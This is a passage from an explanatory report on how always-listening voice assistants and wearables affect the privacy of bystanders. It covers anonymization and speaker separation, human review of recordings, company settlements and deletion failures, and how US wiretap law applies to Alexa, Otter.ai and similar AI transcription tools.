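The 2026 challenge has a tougher attacker. According to *LiveAnon* (2026), the organizers pretrained it on a large amount of voice-converted speech, so the 2026 scores aren't comparable with those from 2024. LiveAnon disguises speech as it arrives, which a device would need to do for a live call or transcript.

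Most of this testing used clean recordings of one person reading English aloud. Tomashenko and colleagues say that current methods can't yet be applied directly to overlapping speakers, so a kitchen full of guests would be a hard case. They also warn that names, places and patterns of interaction can identify people even when the voice does not. For example, the friend would still know who said "Work doesn't know" about a biopsy, even if an artificial voice replaced the speaker's.

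### Keeping only the user's voice

Target-speaker separation removes every voice except that of one enrolled person. The user records a voiceprint, and a neural network uses it to estimate a mask for the mixed sound, as in speech removal, but keeps the cells that match the user's voice. The network needs no voiceprint of anyone else. A simpler design only controls when the device records. Nicolaou and Efstratiou mention an older device, the TILES Audio Recorder, which stored acoustic features only while its wearer was speaking. Such a recorder can still pick up a guest who talks at the same time as the wearer.

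One group of researchers they cite found speech in about 45% of a sample of recordings made near the ear, and estimated that the wearer's own voice fills about 10% of a day. If both figures hold more generally, a wearable that kept only its wearer's voice would discard about three-quarters of the speech it picked up.

Engineers measure separation by how much it improves the ratio of the wanted voice to everything else, in decibels. By Nicolaou and Efstratiou's account, a leading model that separates two voices achieves 24.1 decibels on a standard test. As a ratio of power, that is:

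10^(24.1 / 10) ≈ 257

The unwanted voice becomes very faint but may not disappear. The test uses mixtures of people reading newspaper text, which are easier to separate than overlapping talk in a noisy, echoing kitchen. Background noise and a second voice make it harder to recognize the user, so the network may keep the wrong person's words.

Even perfect separation would not keep the biopsy private. The friend might reply, "Oh no, a biopsy? When do you get the result?" and "Of course I won't tell anyone at work." The friend's replies contain nearly everything the guest said. Separation protects the guest's voice and exact words. It works well when the guest tells a long story and the friend mostly nods, but much less well when the friend repeats things back.

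### Is on-device processing enough?

A good reason to prefer on-device processing is that a company can't leak or misuse sound it never receives. This protects users and their guests from the company's employees and from anyone who breaks into its servers.

But, like Bee's encryption, it doesn't limit what the user learns. Even without an internet connection, a phone could transcribe the whole dinner conversation for the friend.

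Deleting the audio doesn't solve this either, because the transcript keeps what the guest said, and a device never needs to delete it to save space. At the roughly 20,000 words a day that Bee's engineer estimates for one wearer, with about six characters a word, a year of transcripts would take up:

20,000 × 6 × 365 ≈ 44 million bytes

That is about as much as a dozen phone photos. How long the device should keep the text is a separate decision from where it processes the sound.

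A company can also change its software, as Amazon did when it withdrew the option to keep Echo voice commands off its servers. A software update could not have removed a filter built into the microphone's circuit, but that filter would also have prevented the Echo from understanding commands.

A better test than whether the data stays on the device is what someone who knows the guest could learn from the user's unlocked phone. An alarm detector easily passes this test, but a complete private transcript fails however good the encryption, because anyone using the unlocked phone could read what the guest said.

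### Which method fits which function

| Function | Speech it needs | Suitable processing | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm alert | None | Loudness readings in a narrow band | Time of the alert |
| Log of cooking and cleaning | None | Ultrasound, or speech removal before analysis | Household routines and signs of visitors |
| Counting the user's coughs | None | Cough features, after speech removal | Possibly guests' coughs and traces of voices |
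| The user's reminders and dictation | The user's words | Separation of the user's voice | Whatever the user repeats about others |
| Cloud transcription of a meeting | Everyone's words | Voice anonymization before upload | The full content |
| Live captions | Other people's words | On-device transcription without storage | Nothing, if the software deletes the text |
| Answers to any later question | Potentially everything | None of these methods | Whatever the device stored |

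Captioning software needs to keep the voices that dictation software filters out. A deaf user already knows what they are saying and wants to read what their guest says. The software should transcribe the guest's speech accurately, display it and then delete it. Saving the captions is a different function, and the device should ask separately before doing it.

Cloud transcription suits a meeting that everybody has agreed to record. Anonymization reduces what the company learns about speakers' voices, but it doesn't replace consent, because the company and the user still receive the words.

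The last function is the hardest to protect, but companies could narrow it. An assistant that only tracked the user's promises could extract "call on Thursday" as the conversation happened and discard the rest. It couldn't later tell the user which restaurant somebody had recommended, but many people would probably accept that if they knew what the alternative would store about their friends.

When a device has several functions, the one that needs the most speech determines what the microphone has to capture. An Echo that answers spoken requests needs the speech band, even though its alarm detector does not. Turning the microphone off for a dinner party also turns off the alarm detector. A speaker could instead have a physical switch, like the one on PrivacyMic's prototype, that disconnects the ordinary microphone and leaves only a circuit that measures the loudness of an alarm tone. The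 host would have to set timers by hand, but the speaker could still report a smoke alarm.

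## What happens to recordings after capture

An assistant needs the recording of a request for only the few seconds it takes to interpret and answer it. The company can then delete the clip or keep it, and a clip it keeps may go to a human reviewer, a training set, an advertising system, the user's account history or the police. If the device wakes by mistake and records a guest mentioning her biopsy, there is no request to answer, so the company has no reason to keep the clip in the user's account history.

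### The reviewers

In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people to help improve Alexa, partly by listening to recordings. The article, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) carried, draws on interviews with seven people who had worked on the program. Reviewers transcribed and annotated clips so that engineers could correct the software's mistakes. Two workers in Bucharest said a reviewer handled up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. Reviewers also had to transcribe accidental recordings, as many as 100 a day.

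Most of the reviewers' work was dull. They sometimes shared amusing clips in internal chat rooms, and two said they had heard what they believed was a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. The company also said reviewers had no direct access to information identifying the customer. Bloomberg saw a screenshot with the customer's first name, account number and device serial number.

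Three months later, the Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than a thousand leaked Google Assistant recordings. In 153 of them, nobody had given the "Okay Google" command, according to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. Those clips included bedroom conversations, family arguments and professional phone calls. Google had replaced user names with serial numbers, but the reporters heard addresses in the recordings and used them to find the speakers. One couple recognized the voices of their son and grandchild.

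That summer, an Apple contractor told the Guardian that people grading Siri's responses regularly heard confidential medical details, drug deals and sex. MIT Technology Review noted that Apple customers could avoid having their recordings reviewed only by not using Siri.

About 15% of the leaked Google clips were recorded by accident, compared with roughly 1% of Alexa recordings in the Garner figures. Detectors may have improved since 2019, but the way Google selected clips for review probably explains part of the difference. VRT NWS reports that Google sent reviewers commands its software had trouble interpreting, and a remark that was never meant as a command is especially hard to interpret as one. Reviewing difficult clips is a sensible way to find errors, but it means reviewers hear a disproportionate number of conversations between people who weren't talking to the device.

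Google said in Google's *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that reviewers heard only about 0.2% of clips. At the 240 recordings a month that the Garner figures imply for an average Alexa device, that share would be:

240 × 12 × 0.002 ≈ 6 clips per device per year

Google said it told reviewers not to transcribe background conversations. VRT's sources described writing out every cough. Even if reviewers followed Google's rule, they would have to listen to a background conversation before deciding not to transcribe it.

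### What the companies changed

Google first promised action against the reviewer who had leaked the recordings, then apologized to users in September 2019. Google's *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* explains that the company had paused human review worldwide and would include people's audio only if they confirmed they wanted to take part. Google later resumed the program on those terms, according to Android Central's *Humans can review your Google assistant recordings again*.

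Apple also suspended its program and apologized. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), it promised to stop keeping audio by default, to let only its own employees listen to clips from people who opted in, and to try to delete accidental recordings. Amazon made a smaller change, keeping recordings in the review pool by default but letting customers remove theirs through a setting in the app, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Gives Option to Disable Human Review on Alexa* (2019).

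The table gives the most recent terms found for each company. Google's and Amazon's are older than Apple's, and Google has since begun replacing Assistant with Gemini, which has its own settings.

| Company | Audio | Transcripts | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (2026) | Not stored unless the user opts in, then kept up to two years | Kept up to two years by default | Audio by opt-in only, some transcripts by default |
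| Google (2019) | Not stored unless the user opts in | Not covered in the announcement | Audio by opt-in only |
| Amazon (2019–2025) | Kept until the user deletes it, unless they choose 3 months, 18 months or no storage | Kept indefinitely by default as of 2023 | Included unless the user opts out |

Apple protects audio more strongly than text. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, allows the company to keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years, use them to train its models and have people review some of them, all without an opt-in. Apple may keep reviewed transcripts longer. A separate page, *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, sets similar time limits for audio from users who opt in.

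Human review should be opt-in for transcripts as well as audio, since a reviewer can learn about a biopsy from either. A host who opts in still can't agree on a guest's behalf, a problem none of the three companies has solved. Companies should therefore filter out suspected false wakes before review. When one gets through, the reviewer should be able to press a button that deletes the clip and records only that a false wake occurred. Amazon formerly required reviewers to transcribe accidental recordings like any others.

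### Advertising and two settlements

Customers sued Apple and Google in 2019 over accidental recordings. Users in the Google case also complained of ads targeted using conversations that Assistant had recorded by mistake, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and the case settled before any court decided whether this had happened. Apple says in *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) that it has never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or made it available for advertising.

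An advertisement that follows a conversation is weak evidence that a device recording was used to target it, because people often search the web for things they talk about. A controlled test is more informative. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues set up Echo accounts that used different kinds of Alexa apps, then compared the advertisements each account received. They found that Amazon inferred interests from these voice interactions and used those interests to target ads. The interactions were deliberate, so the study doesn't show that false wakes affect advertising.

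In a September 2025 order, Judge Jeffrey White of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the $95 million Siri settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). It covers US owners and buyers of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained through unintended activations between September 2014 and the end of 2024. A guest who owned no Siri device couldn't claim, even if a host's HomePod had recorded her.

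People could claim up to $20 per device for as many as five devices. They received about $8.02 per device, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* reports that payments began in January 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated Apple's possible liability at up to $1.5 billion. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* reports that Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish an explanation of its opt-in program. The deletion probably matters more to bystanders than the money, since it covers their voices whether or not they could file a claim.

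Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave final approval to Google's $68 million settlement on October 13, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). About 1.49 million people filed claims. Device buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people who claim that Assistant recorded them by mistake can expect about $2 to $10. The lawyers get $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs. As of October 19, the court still had to enter a judgment before Google's money could be transferred.

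The payments to people whose conversations Google recorded are smaller partly because those people had a weaker legal position. Before the settlement, Freeman had allowed only the buyers to proceed as a class, on contract and unfair-competition claims, and had refused to certify a class of users with accidental recordings. Neither settlement establishes that a company broke the law.

### Children's recordings and incomplete deletion

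In May 2023, the US government sued Amazon over its handling of Alexa data, especially children's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had investigated the company. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default.

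Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to respond to their commands, to let parents review the recordings, and to improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a command takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever. It accepted, however, that children's recordings were valuable for training, because children speak differently from adults.

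According to the complaint, until mid-2019 Amazon deleted only the audio when adults or parents deleted a recording. The play button and the text both disappeared from the screen, so users had reason to think both were gone, but Amazon kept the transcripts in other storage and continued to use them to improve its products. For about a year, 30,000 employees also had access to users' voice recordings, though roughly half had no business need for it.

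Amazon had similar trouble deleting location data from the Alexa app. In February 2018 it discovered that it was keeping data users had asked it to delete. It wrongly marked the problem as fixed that October and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. By then the data had spread to several storage systems, so deleting it from only one left it in the others.

Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to a $25 million penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete audio and full transcripts when a user asks. Amazon must also delete the personal information in a child's profile after 18 months without use, unless a parent asks to keep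 it.

The order doesn't cover voice data that Amazon can't reasonably link to a person, or messages a user has sent to somebody else. The second exception makes sense for a message the user meant to send, but less sense for a recording like the one from Portland. Amazon can't use deleted data to create or improve a model, but it can keep using any model it built before the deletion.

That last exception is understandable, because removing one clip's influence from a trained model is difficult and retraining after every request would be impractical. If a company held new clips for 30 days before using them for training, users would have time to delete a mistaken recording before it affected a model. This delay would help the guest only if the host noticed the recording.

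Deleting a clip should also delete everything the software derived from it. Suppose a clip of the guest produced a transcript, a summary, a reminder to call her on Thursday and an advertising category for health. Deleting only the audio would leave four records of her news. To find them all, the company has to label each one with the clip it came from. The FTC advises businesses to check backups and separate databases too.

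Apple stores Siri transcripts under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the user's account. This makes it harder to profile one person, but presumably also makes it difficult for Apple to find that person's transcripts on request. Apple explains how to delete the copies on a device but doesn't describe a way to delete individual transcripts from its servers. If a company can't find a record in order to delete it, it should keep the record for days or weeks rather than two years.

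### Sending a recording and saving it

Amazon withdrew the Echo's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" option on March 28, 2025. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that Amazon told affected customers its new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. If customers took no action, Amazon switched them to "Don't save recordings".

Under the old setting, the speaker turned a command into text locally, so Amazon never had the audio to review, leak or hand over. Amazon does receive the audio under the new setting, and promises to delete it after processing. It may well keep that promise, but the 2023 case shows why a customer might prefer not to depend on it.

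Alexa customers who choose not to save recordings lose features. The Conversation (2025) reports that the choice disables Alexa's personalization, and *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) mentions the loss of Voice ID. In principle, recognizing an enrolled user requires a stored voiceprint but not a recording of every request. Amazon should let customers keep a voiceprint without saving recordings, so that a household doesn't have to save its guests' voices to get personalized answers.

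A large model in the cloud can understand requests that a small one on the speaker would get wrong, but setting a timer or turning off a light doesn't require one. The speaker could have handled those commands locally and sent only the harder ones to the cloud, which would have kept some of the old protection and still allowed the new features.

### A stranger's recordings

In 2018, a German customer asked Amazon for a copy of his data under European privacy law. The company sent him a link that also gave access to about 1,700 Alexa recordings of a man he didn't know. The customer had never owned an Alexa device. The German magazine *c't*, which reported the case that December, identified the man and his girlfriend from names and other details in the recordings. Amazon blamed human error and called it an isolated case.

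Amazon made the mistake while trying to comply with a privacy right, and the same export would have been harmless if it had gone to the right person. Companies can reduce the risk by checking that the account number on every file matches that of the person asking, and by delivering recordings only inside the customer's own account. If these safeguards fail, the damage depends on how much the company has stored. With a 30-day limit on storage, a similar mistake would expose a month of requests instead of a household's whole history.

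### Police and courts

Stored Echo recordings first drew wide attention during the police investigation of Victor Collins's death in a hot tub at James Bates's home in Bentonville, Arkansas, in November 2015. Police charged Bates with murder and obtained a warrant for data from his Echo. Amazon turned over account details and purchase records but resisted giving police the recordings. In a February 2017 motion, it argued that the First Amendment protected both users' requests and Alexa's replies, so the state should have to show a compelling need for the recordings.

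The court never had to rule on that argument, because Bates agreed to the disclosure and Amazon provided the recordings that March. Prosecutors dropped the charge later that year, saying the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation. Nothing made public indicates that the recordings were the deciding factor.

An Echo is unlikely to hold a full account of an evening, though a false wake might capture something important. A wristband that transcribes all day could hold much more. Encryption may prevent the company from reading the transcripts, but police could still seek the user's phone. Bates's agreement also shows that an account holder can release recordings of other people's voices, which leaves bystanders in a weak position.

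These recordings could clear an innocent person or help solve a serious crime, so it would be wrong for a company to destroy them after receiving a valid demand. But their possible value as evidence does not justify recording more or keeping everything in case police ask. A company should set its retention period by what the product needs, require proper legal process, and give police only recordings from the dates and devices the demand covers.

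Courts can also require companies to keep data that they would otherwise delete. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit involving The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs even if users deleted them. The obligation to keep new data ended that September. A similar order could apply to transcripts from a listening device, so companies should tell users that a legal order can delay deletion. The most reliable protection is to delete data before a dispute makes it relevant, or not to collect it.

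### Do assistants need customers' recordings?

Google argued in 2019 that human review was critical to making speech technology work across languages and accents. The argument has some force, because people mumble, children mispronounce words, and kitchens add noise and echo. Real requests also reveal problems that engineers wouldn't think to test for. Better recognition also helps bystanders if it leads to fewer false wakes.

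Companies don't necessarily need recordings from everyone by default. In his statement on the Amazon case, Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law" (*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, 2023). This addresses what companies may do with data they hold unlawfully, but not whether an opt-in sample would be good enough.

For measuring errors, it usually would be. The number of clips needed depends mainly on the error rate and the precision required, and hardly at all on how many customers the company has. Suppose engineers want to measure an error rate of about 5% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence:

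clips needed = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² ≈ 7,300

A reviewer working at Amazon's reported maximum speed could finish these in about eight shifts. If 1% of a million users opted in and each made 240 recordings a month, the company would have 2.4 million clips a month to choose from. Even separate measurements for dozens of accents would use only a small part of that.

Users who volunteer their recordings may not resemble other users. If few older people or recent immigrants opt in, the company could miss the errors that affect them most, however many clips it has. It can correct this by paying people from those groups to record requests at home, with the agreement of everyone present. That costs more than using customers' recordings without asking, but the company would know more about the speakers and could measure errors for each group properly.

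Training needs far more audio than measurement, but developers can get it from other sources. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web rather than from smart speakers in homes. Web audio raises its own consent questions and includes few recordings of people shouting at a speaker over a running tap. Engineers can add noise and room echo, as Laput and colleagues did with sound effects, then fill the remaining gaps with paid and opt-in recordings. Devices can also do some training locally and send back changes to the model instead of the audio. Those changes can still reveal information about the data, so this method needs further safeguards.

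Apple and Google have both run their assistants with opt-in audio for years, which is good evidence that the policy is practical. Its effect on accuracy is unclear, because neither company appears to have published error rates from before and after the change. A company that wants an exception to opt-in should have to publish that comparison, including how much worse its software performs with substitute data and for whom.

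False wakes are the hardest case for this policy. A sound that wrongly triggered the detector is a particularly useful training example, and such sounds are rare in ordinary speech. But engineers can produce many more without recording private conversations. Schönherr and colleagues' word-distance method finds phrases likely to cause false wakes, and paid speakers could read those phrases in different accents and rooms. Volunteers could also contribute accidental recordings made while they were alone.

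Accidental recordings of anyone else should not become training data. If a company can show that the substitutes leave a serious gap, a narrow exception might cover the fraction of a second that resembled the wake word, provided the device cuts out that clip and sends it only with the user's permission. The next ten seconds, in which the guest talked about her biopsy, are not needed to train the detector.

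## When listening counts as illegal interception in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act covers face-to-face conversation as well as phone calls, so recording with a device on a wrist or a kitchen counter can break the law even if no one is on the phone. Congress passed the Act in 1968, when people worried about hidden microphones and tapped phones, and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. It applies to individuals as well as companies, so if somebody illegally recorded the guest talking about her biopsy, she could in principle sue both Amazon and her friend.

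### What the Wiretap Act prohibits

The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a "wire, oral, or electronic communication". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, speech in a room is an oral communication only if the speaker shows that they expect nobody to intercept their words and the circumstances justify that expectation.

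The expectation is about interception, which is different from being overheard. The guest knows her host and her friend can hear her, but she can still expect that no device is capturing what she says. The Justice Department's *Definitions*, a guide for prosecutors, treats the test as one of justifiable privacy, which people normally have at home or in an office but not in a jail cell or an open field. A café is somewhere in between. In Kee v. City of Rowlett (2001), a federal appeals court considered how loudly people had spoken, whether others were close enough to hear, and whether hearing them took special technology.

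Intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents with a device. "Contents" covers any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of what somebody said. Before 1986 it also covered who was talking and the fact that they had talked, but Congress removed both. A note that the guest's biopsy result is due on Thursday therefore counts as contents, but a log showing that she and the host talked for an hour does not, although software may have had to capture their words briefly to produce it.

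The interception must also be intentional. Federal courts take this to mean that a person acted "purposefully and deliberately and not as a result of accident or mistake" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). This element is the hardest to apply to ambient listening, because people turn the software on deliberately but don't choose what it picks up.

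### Exceptions and damages

A participant in a conversation may record it, and so may anyone who has one participant's prior consent. In the kitchen, the friend's consent lets her use the wristband and lets the company transcribe for her, but only while she is part of the conversation.

Consent can be implied. The Justice Department's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* gives the example of surveillance devices that protect a bank or an apartment building. In the department's view, the interception should be no broader than that protection requires, and a participant should have been told about it. A sign under a security camera meets the notice condition more easily than a green light on a wristband does.

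One participant's consent doesn't make an interception legal if its purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). If the friend records the guest in order to blackmail her, the recording is illegal even though the friend took part in the conversation. If the friend records innocently and thinks of blackmail a month later, this rule probably doesn't apply, because it depends on the purpose at the time of the recording.

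Lawyers disagree about whether the recording itself can be the tort. In a brief to a federal appeals court, the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce (2025) argues that it can't, and that Congress was thinking of blackmail and espionage when it wrote the exception. The first point is persuasive, because if invading someone's privacy by recording them counted as the unlawful purpose, one-party consent would fail in most of the cases where anyone needed it. But a company may also plan to do something wrongful with the recording afterward, which would be a separate act. According to the law firm MoFo, people suing the transcription company Otter.ai are relying on this exception.

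The Act also excludes hearing aids and "similar" devices from its definition of an intercepting device, as long as they correct poor hearing "to not better than normal". Glasses that caption speech for a deaf wearer have a good claim to count as similar. Even if the captions include talk from the next table, the wearer learns only what a hearing person in the same seat could hear. The argument is weaker if the microphones pick up a whisper across the room, or if the glasses save the captions, since normal hearing doesn't create a searchable record.

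Violations carry up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* puts the maximum fine at $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organizations. Victims can also sue. In most civil cases, the U.S. Code allows a court to award the victim's losses plus the violator's profits, or a fixed sum if that is larger:

fixed sum = the greater of $10,000 and $100 × days of violation

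The daily rate matters only after 100 days. At the average of 2.4 false wakes a month from the Garner case, an Echo would take about three and a half years to record somebody by mistake on 100 separate days. Most people who won would therefore get at most $10,000, which is far more than the about $8 per device that Apple's customers received in the Siri settlement.

### Stricter rules in California and Washington

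States can require more than federal law does. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists Texas, New York and Washington, DC among the places where one participant's consent is enough. California and Washington State require every participant's consent, but they protect different kinds of conversation.

Section 632 of California's Penal Code prohibits using an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone in it. The state's supreme court has ruled that a conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. If the kitchen were in California, the friend would need consent from both the guest and the host. In a crowded café, she might not need anyone's consent, because people there can often expect to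 be overheard.

Washington's statute protects a "private conversation" from any device "designed to record or transmit" it. One participant can obtain everyone's consent by announcing, in a reasonably effective way, that a recording is about to start, as long as the recording includes the announcement. A guest who hears the announcement and keeps talking has consented, even if she felt unable to object.

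### Commands and false wakes in Garner v. Amazon

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington applied several of these laws to Alexa in its order of March 31, 2026. By then the case had become much smaller. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022) reports that Judge Lasnik dismissed the wiretap claims of registered users because they had consented when they set up their devices. That left people who lived with an Alexa device somebody else had registered.

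In July 2025, Lasnik refused to let this group sue as a class. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), the plaintiffs had offered no way to work out how many unauthorized recordings Amazon had made of each person. Four people from Washington, Florida, New Hampshire and Maryland still had individual claims.

Lasnik treated commands and false wakes differently. When a person asks Alexa for the weather, Amazon is a party to the communication, so federal law allows it to record. The person has also implicitly consented under Washington law, because the device can't follow a command without recording it. Neither argument works for a false wake. A remark to a spouse isn't addressed to Amazon, and the spouse can hear it without the device.

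Amazon also argued that its terms bind everyone who uses Alexa on a customer's account. Lasnik rejected this, reasoning that using an appliance somebody else bought doesn't make a person a party to the purchase contract. That reasoning also helps guests, who have even less connection to the contract than the people in the case.

The result differed for two of the spouses because of how each couple had acquired their device. Michael McNealy of New Hampshire bought an Alexa device with his wife. He had given her permission to act for him with electronic equipment and asked her to set up particular functions. Lasnik found that she had registered the device as his agent, so her agreement to Amazon's terms was also his, and his claim failed. Lorlie Tesoriero of Washington apparently had no part in her husband's decision to buy one. Amazon pointed to her statement that she leaves technical matters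 to him, but she had said this when describing who unpacked and assembled the device. Lasnik decided this didn't prove she had authorized her husband to accept a contract for her.

Tesoriero's claim under Washington law covers only recordings from before she sued in 2021. She had used Alexa and created a voice profile, but nothing showed that she knew it could record conversations that weren't meant for it. Lasnik ruled that she had implicitly consented to any recordings after she sued, because by then she clearly knew about false wakes and she kept living with the device and using it.

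This rule is harsh for people who share a home. Tesoriero could keep her legal protection only by persuading her husband to get rid of the device or by moving out. A person can know that a device might record her without being willing to let it, especially if someone else decides whether it stays plugged in.

Several questions remain for trial, including whether Amazon's false-wake recordings were intentional. Nobody at Amazon chose to record a particular remark, but the company sold the devices knowing that about 1% of their recordings would be mistakes. A jury could reasonably decide either way. The jury would also have to consider whether the plaintiffs should have known, before they sued, that an Alexa device in the home might record them.

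Under Washington law, the court also has to decide whether each clip contains a private conversation. A few unintelligible words may not qualify, but ten seconds of the guest explaining her biopsy probably would, so someone will have to review the recordings one at a time. The Florida and Maryland claims continue because Amazon offered no separate analysis of those states' laws.

Amazon may have another defense to the federal claims, which isn't among the arguments Lasnik lists. Federal law requires only one participant's consent, and registered users have given theirs. If the host registered the Echo and is talking with the guest when it wakes by mistake, Amazon could argue that the host's consent covers both of them. It could make the same argument about Tesoriero's conversations with her husband. A guest would then have a stronger claim over something she said while the host was out of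 the room.

Lasnik also dismissed the named plaintiffs' consumer protection claim, partly because they had no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading. Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* records an attempt in April to revive the class claim and Amazon's opposition in May. No later ruling appears to have been published.

### Is the company a tool or an eavesdropper?

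Most of the newer cases concern calls and online meetings. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) describe how lawyers who had used wiretap laws against website tracking began using them against AI call-center software. These cases matter for wearables because the issue is whether a company that processes a conversation for one participant is that person's tool or an uninvited listener.

Two California cases from before the web illustrate the difference between recording your own call and having someone else listen in. In Rogers v. Ulrich, a man taped his own phone call and later played it to other people. The court found no violation of section 631, the state's law against tapping calls, because a participant can't secretly eavesdrop on their own conversation. In Ribas v. Clark, a woman had somebody listen in on a call with her ex-husband, and the court found that this could be illegal. The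 dispute over AI software is largely about whether the software is more like the tape recorder or the person listening in.

In Taylor v. ConverseNow, Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, and ordered a delivery. An AI assistant run by ConverseNow, which handles calls for more than a thousand restaurants, thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and credit card number. Taylor says nobody told her that another company was on the line.

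Federal judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a company that records and analyzes a conversation for a client is an outsider to that conversation. Under the "extension" test, the company is treated like a tape recorder unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes, which makes it an outsider. Under the stricter "capability" test, the company is an outsider if it is able to use the conversation that way, even if it never does.

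Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test in August 2025 and let Taylor's case continue. The choice of test may not have changed the outcome, since Taylor alleges that ConverseNow does use calls to improve its software. Illston also allowed a claim under section 632. Taylor's complaint was about her address and card number, though ConverseNow had argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Holland & Knight (2026) report that another California court used the capability test in November 2025, in a case against the call-analysis company Invoca.

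In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation raises the same question about meetings. Otter's software can join an online meeting and transcribe it. The plaintiffs allege that it did so without everyone's consent, and that Otter used their conversations to train its models. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Otter's policy leaves customers to get the consent of the other people in the meeting.

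Otter argued that it only provides a service to the person who invites it. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims to continue. Wealth Solutions Report's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became a Liability* attributes this mainly to Otter keeping conversations to train its own models, which could plausibly make it an independent interceptor. At this stage the judge decides only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would be enough, so Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) goes too far in describing the court as holding that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes the ruling more carefully.

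Judge Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims but let the plaintiffs revise them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs hadn't shown they could reasonably expect privacy in their meetings. People who sue over an ordinary conversation will often have this difficulty.

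A federal court in Illinois had reached a different result in January in Lisota v. Heartland Dental, where a patient sued over calls to her dental provider. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* explains that the provider used a phone system from RingCentral, which recorded, transcribed and analyzed calls with AI. The federal Act excludes equipment that a phone company uses in the ordinary course of its business, and the court applied that exclusion to RingCentral. According to Inside Class Actions, the court considered using call data to refine the AI at least incidental to providing the service.

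In California, training on customers' calls helped make a company an outsider to those calls, while the court in Illinois accepted such training as part of running a phone service. The laws differ, so the decisions don't strictly conflict. Lisota probably wouldn't help a wristband maker much, because the exclusion covers telephone and telegraph equipment, and people talking in a kitchen aren't using any.

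Courts in California aren't all ruling the same way either. In mid-2026, a federal judge there ruled before trial for Papa John's and the call-services company Cognizant. The California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) suggests the decision could limit later claims.

A July 2026 lawsuit against Granola raises the same issue without a visible bot. Granola captures sound directly from a user's computer, so it doesn't appear in the meeting's participant list. According to Baird Holm, the complaint alleges that the company deliberately designed it to work without telling everyone on the call. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* lists federal and California wiretap claims among the allegations. The federal claim faces an obstacle because the person who opens Granola is usually a participant and has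 consented. The plaintiffs would have to show that the recording had a criminal or tortious purpose, or that this person's consent didn't cover what Granola did.

Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* describes a lawsuit that is closer to the situation of somebody near a wearable, a recent California complaint about software that records and transcribes patients' visits with their doctors. As with a wristband, the conversation is face to face, one participant has brought in the software, and a company may receive the sound.

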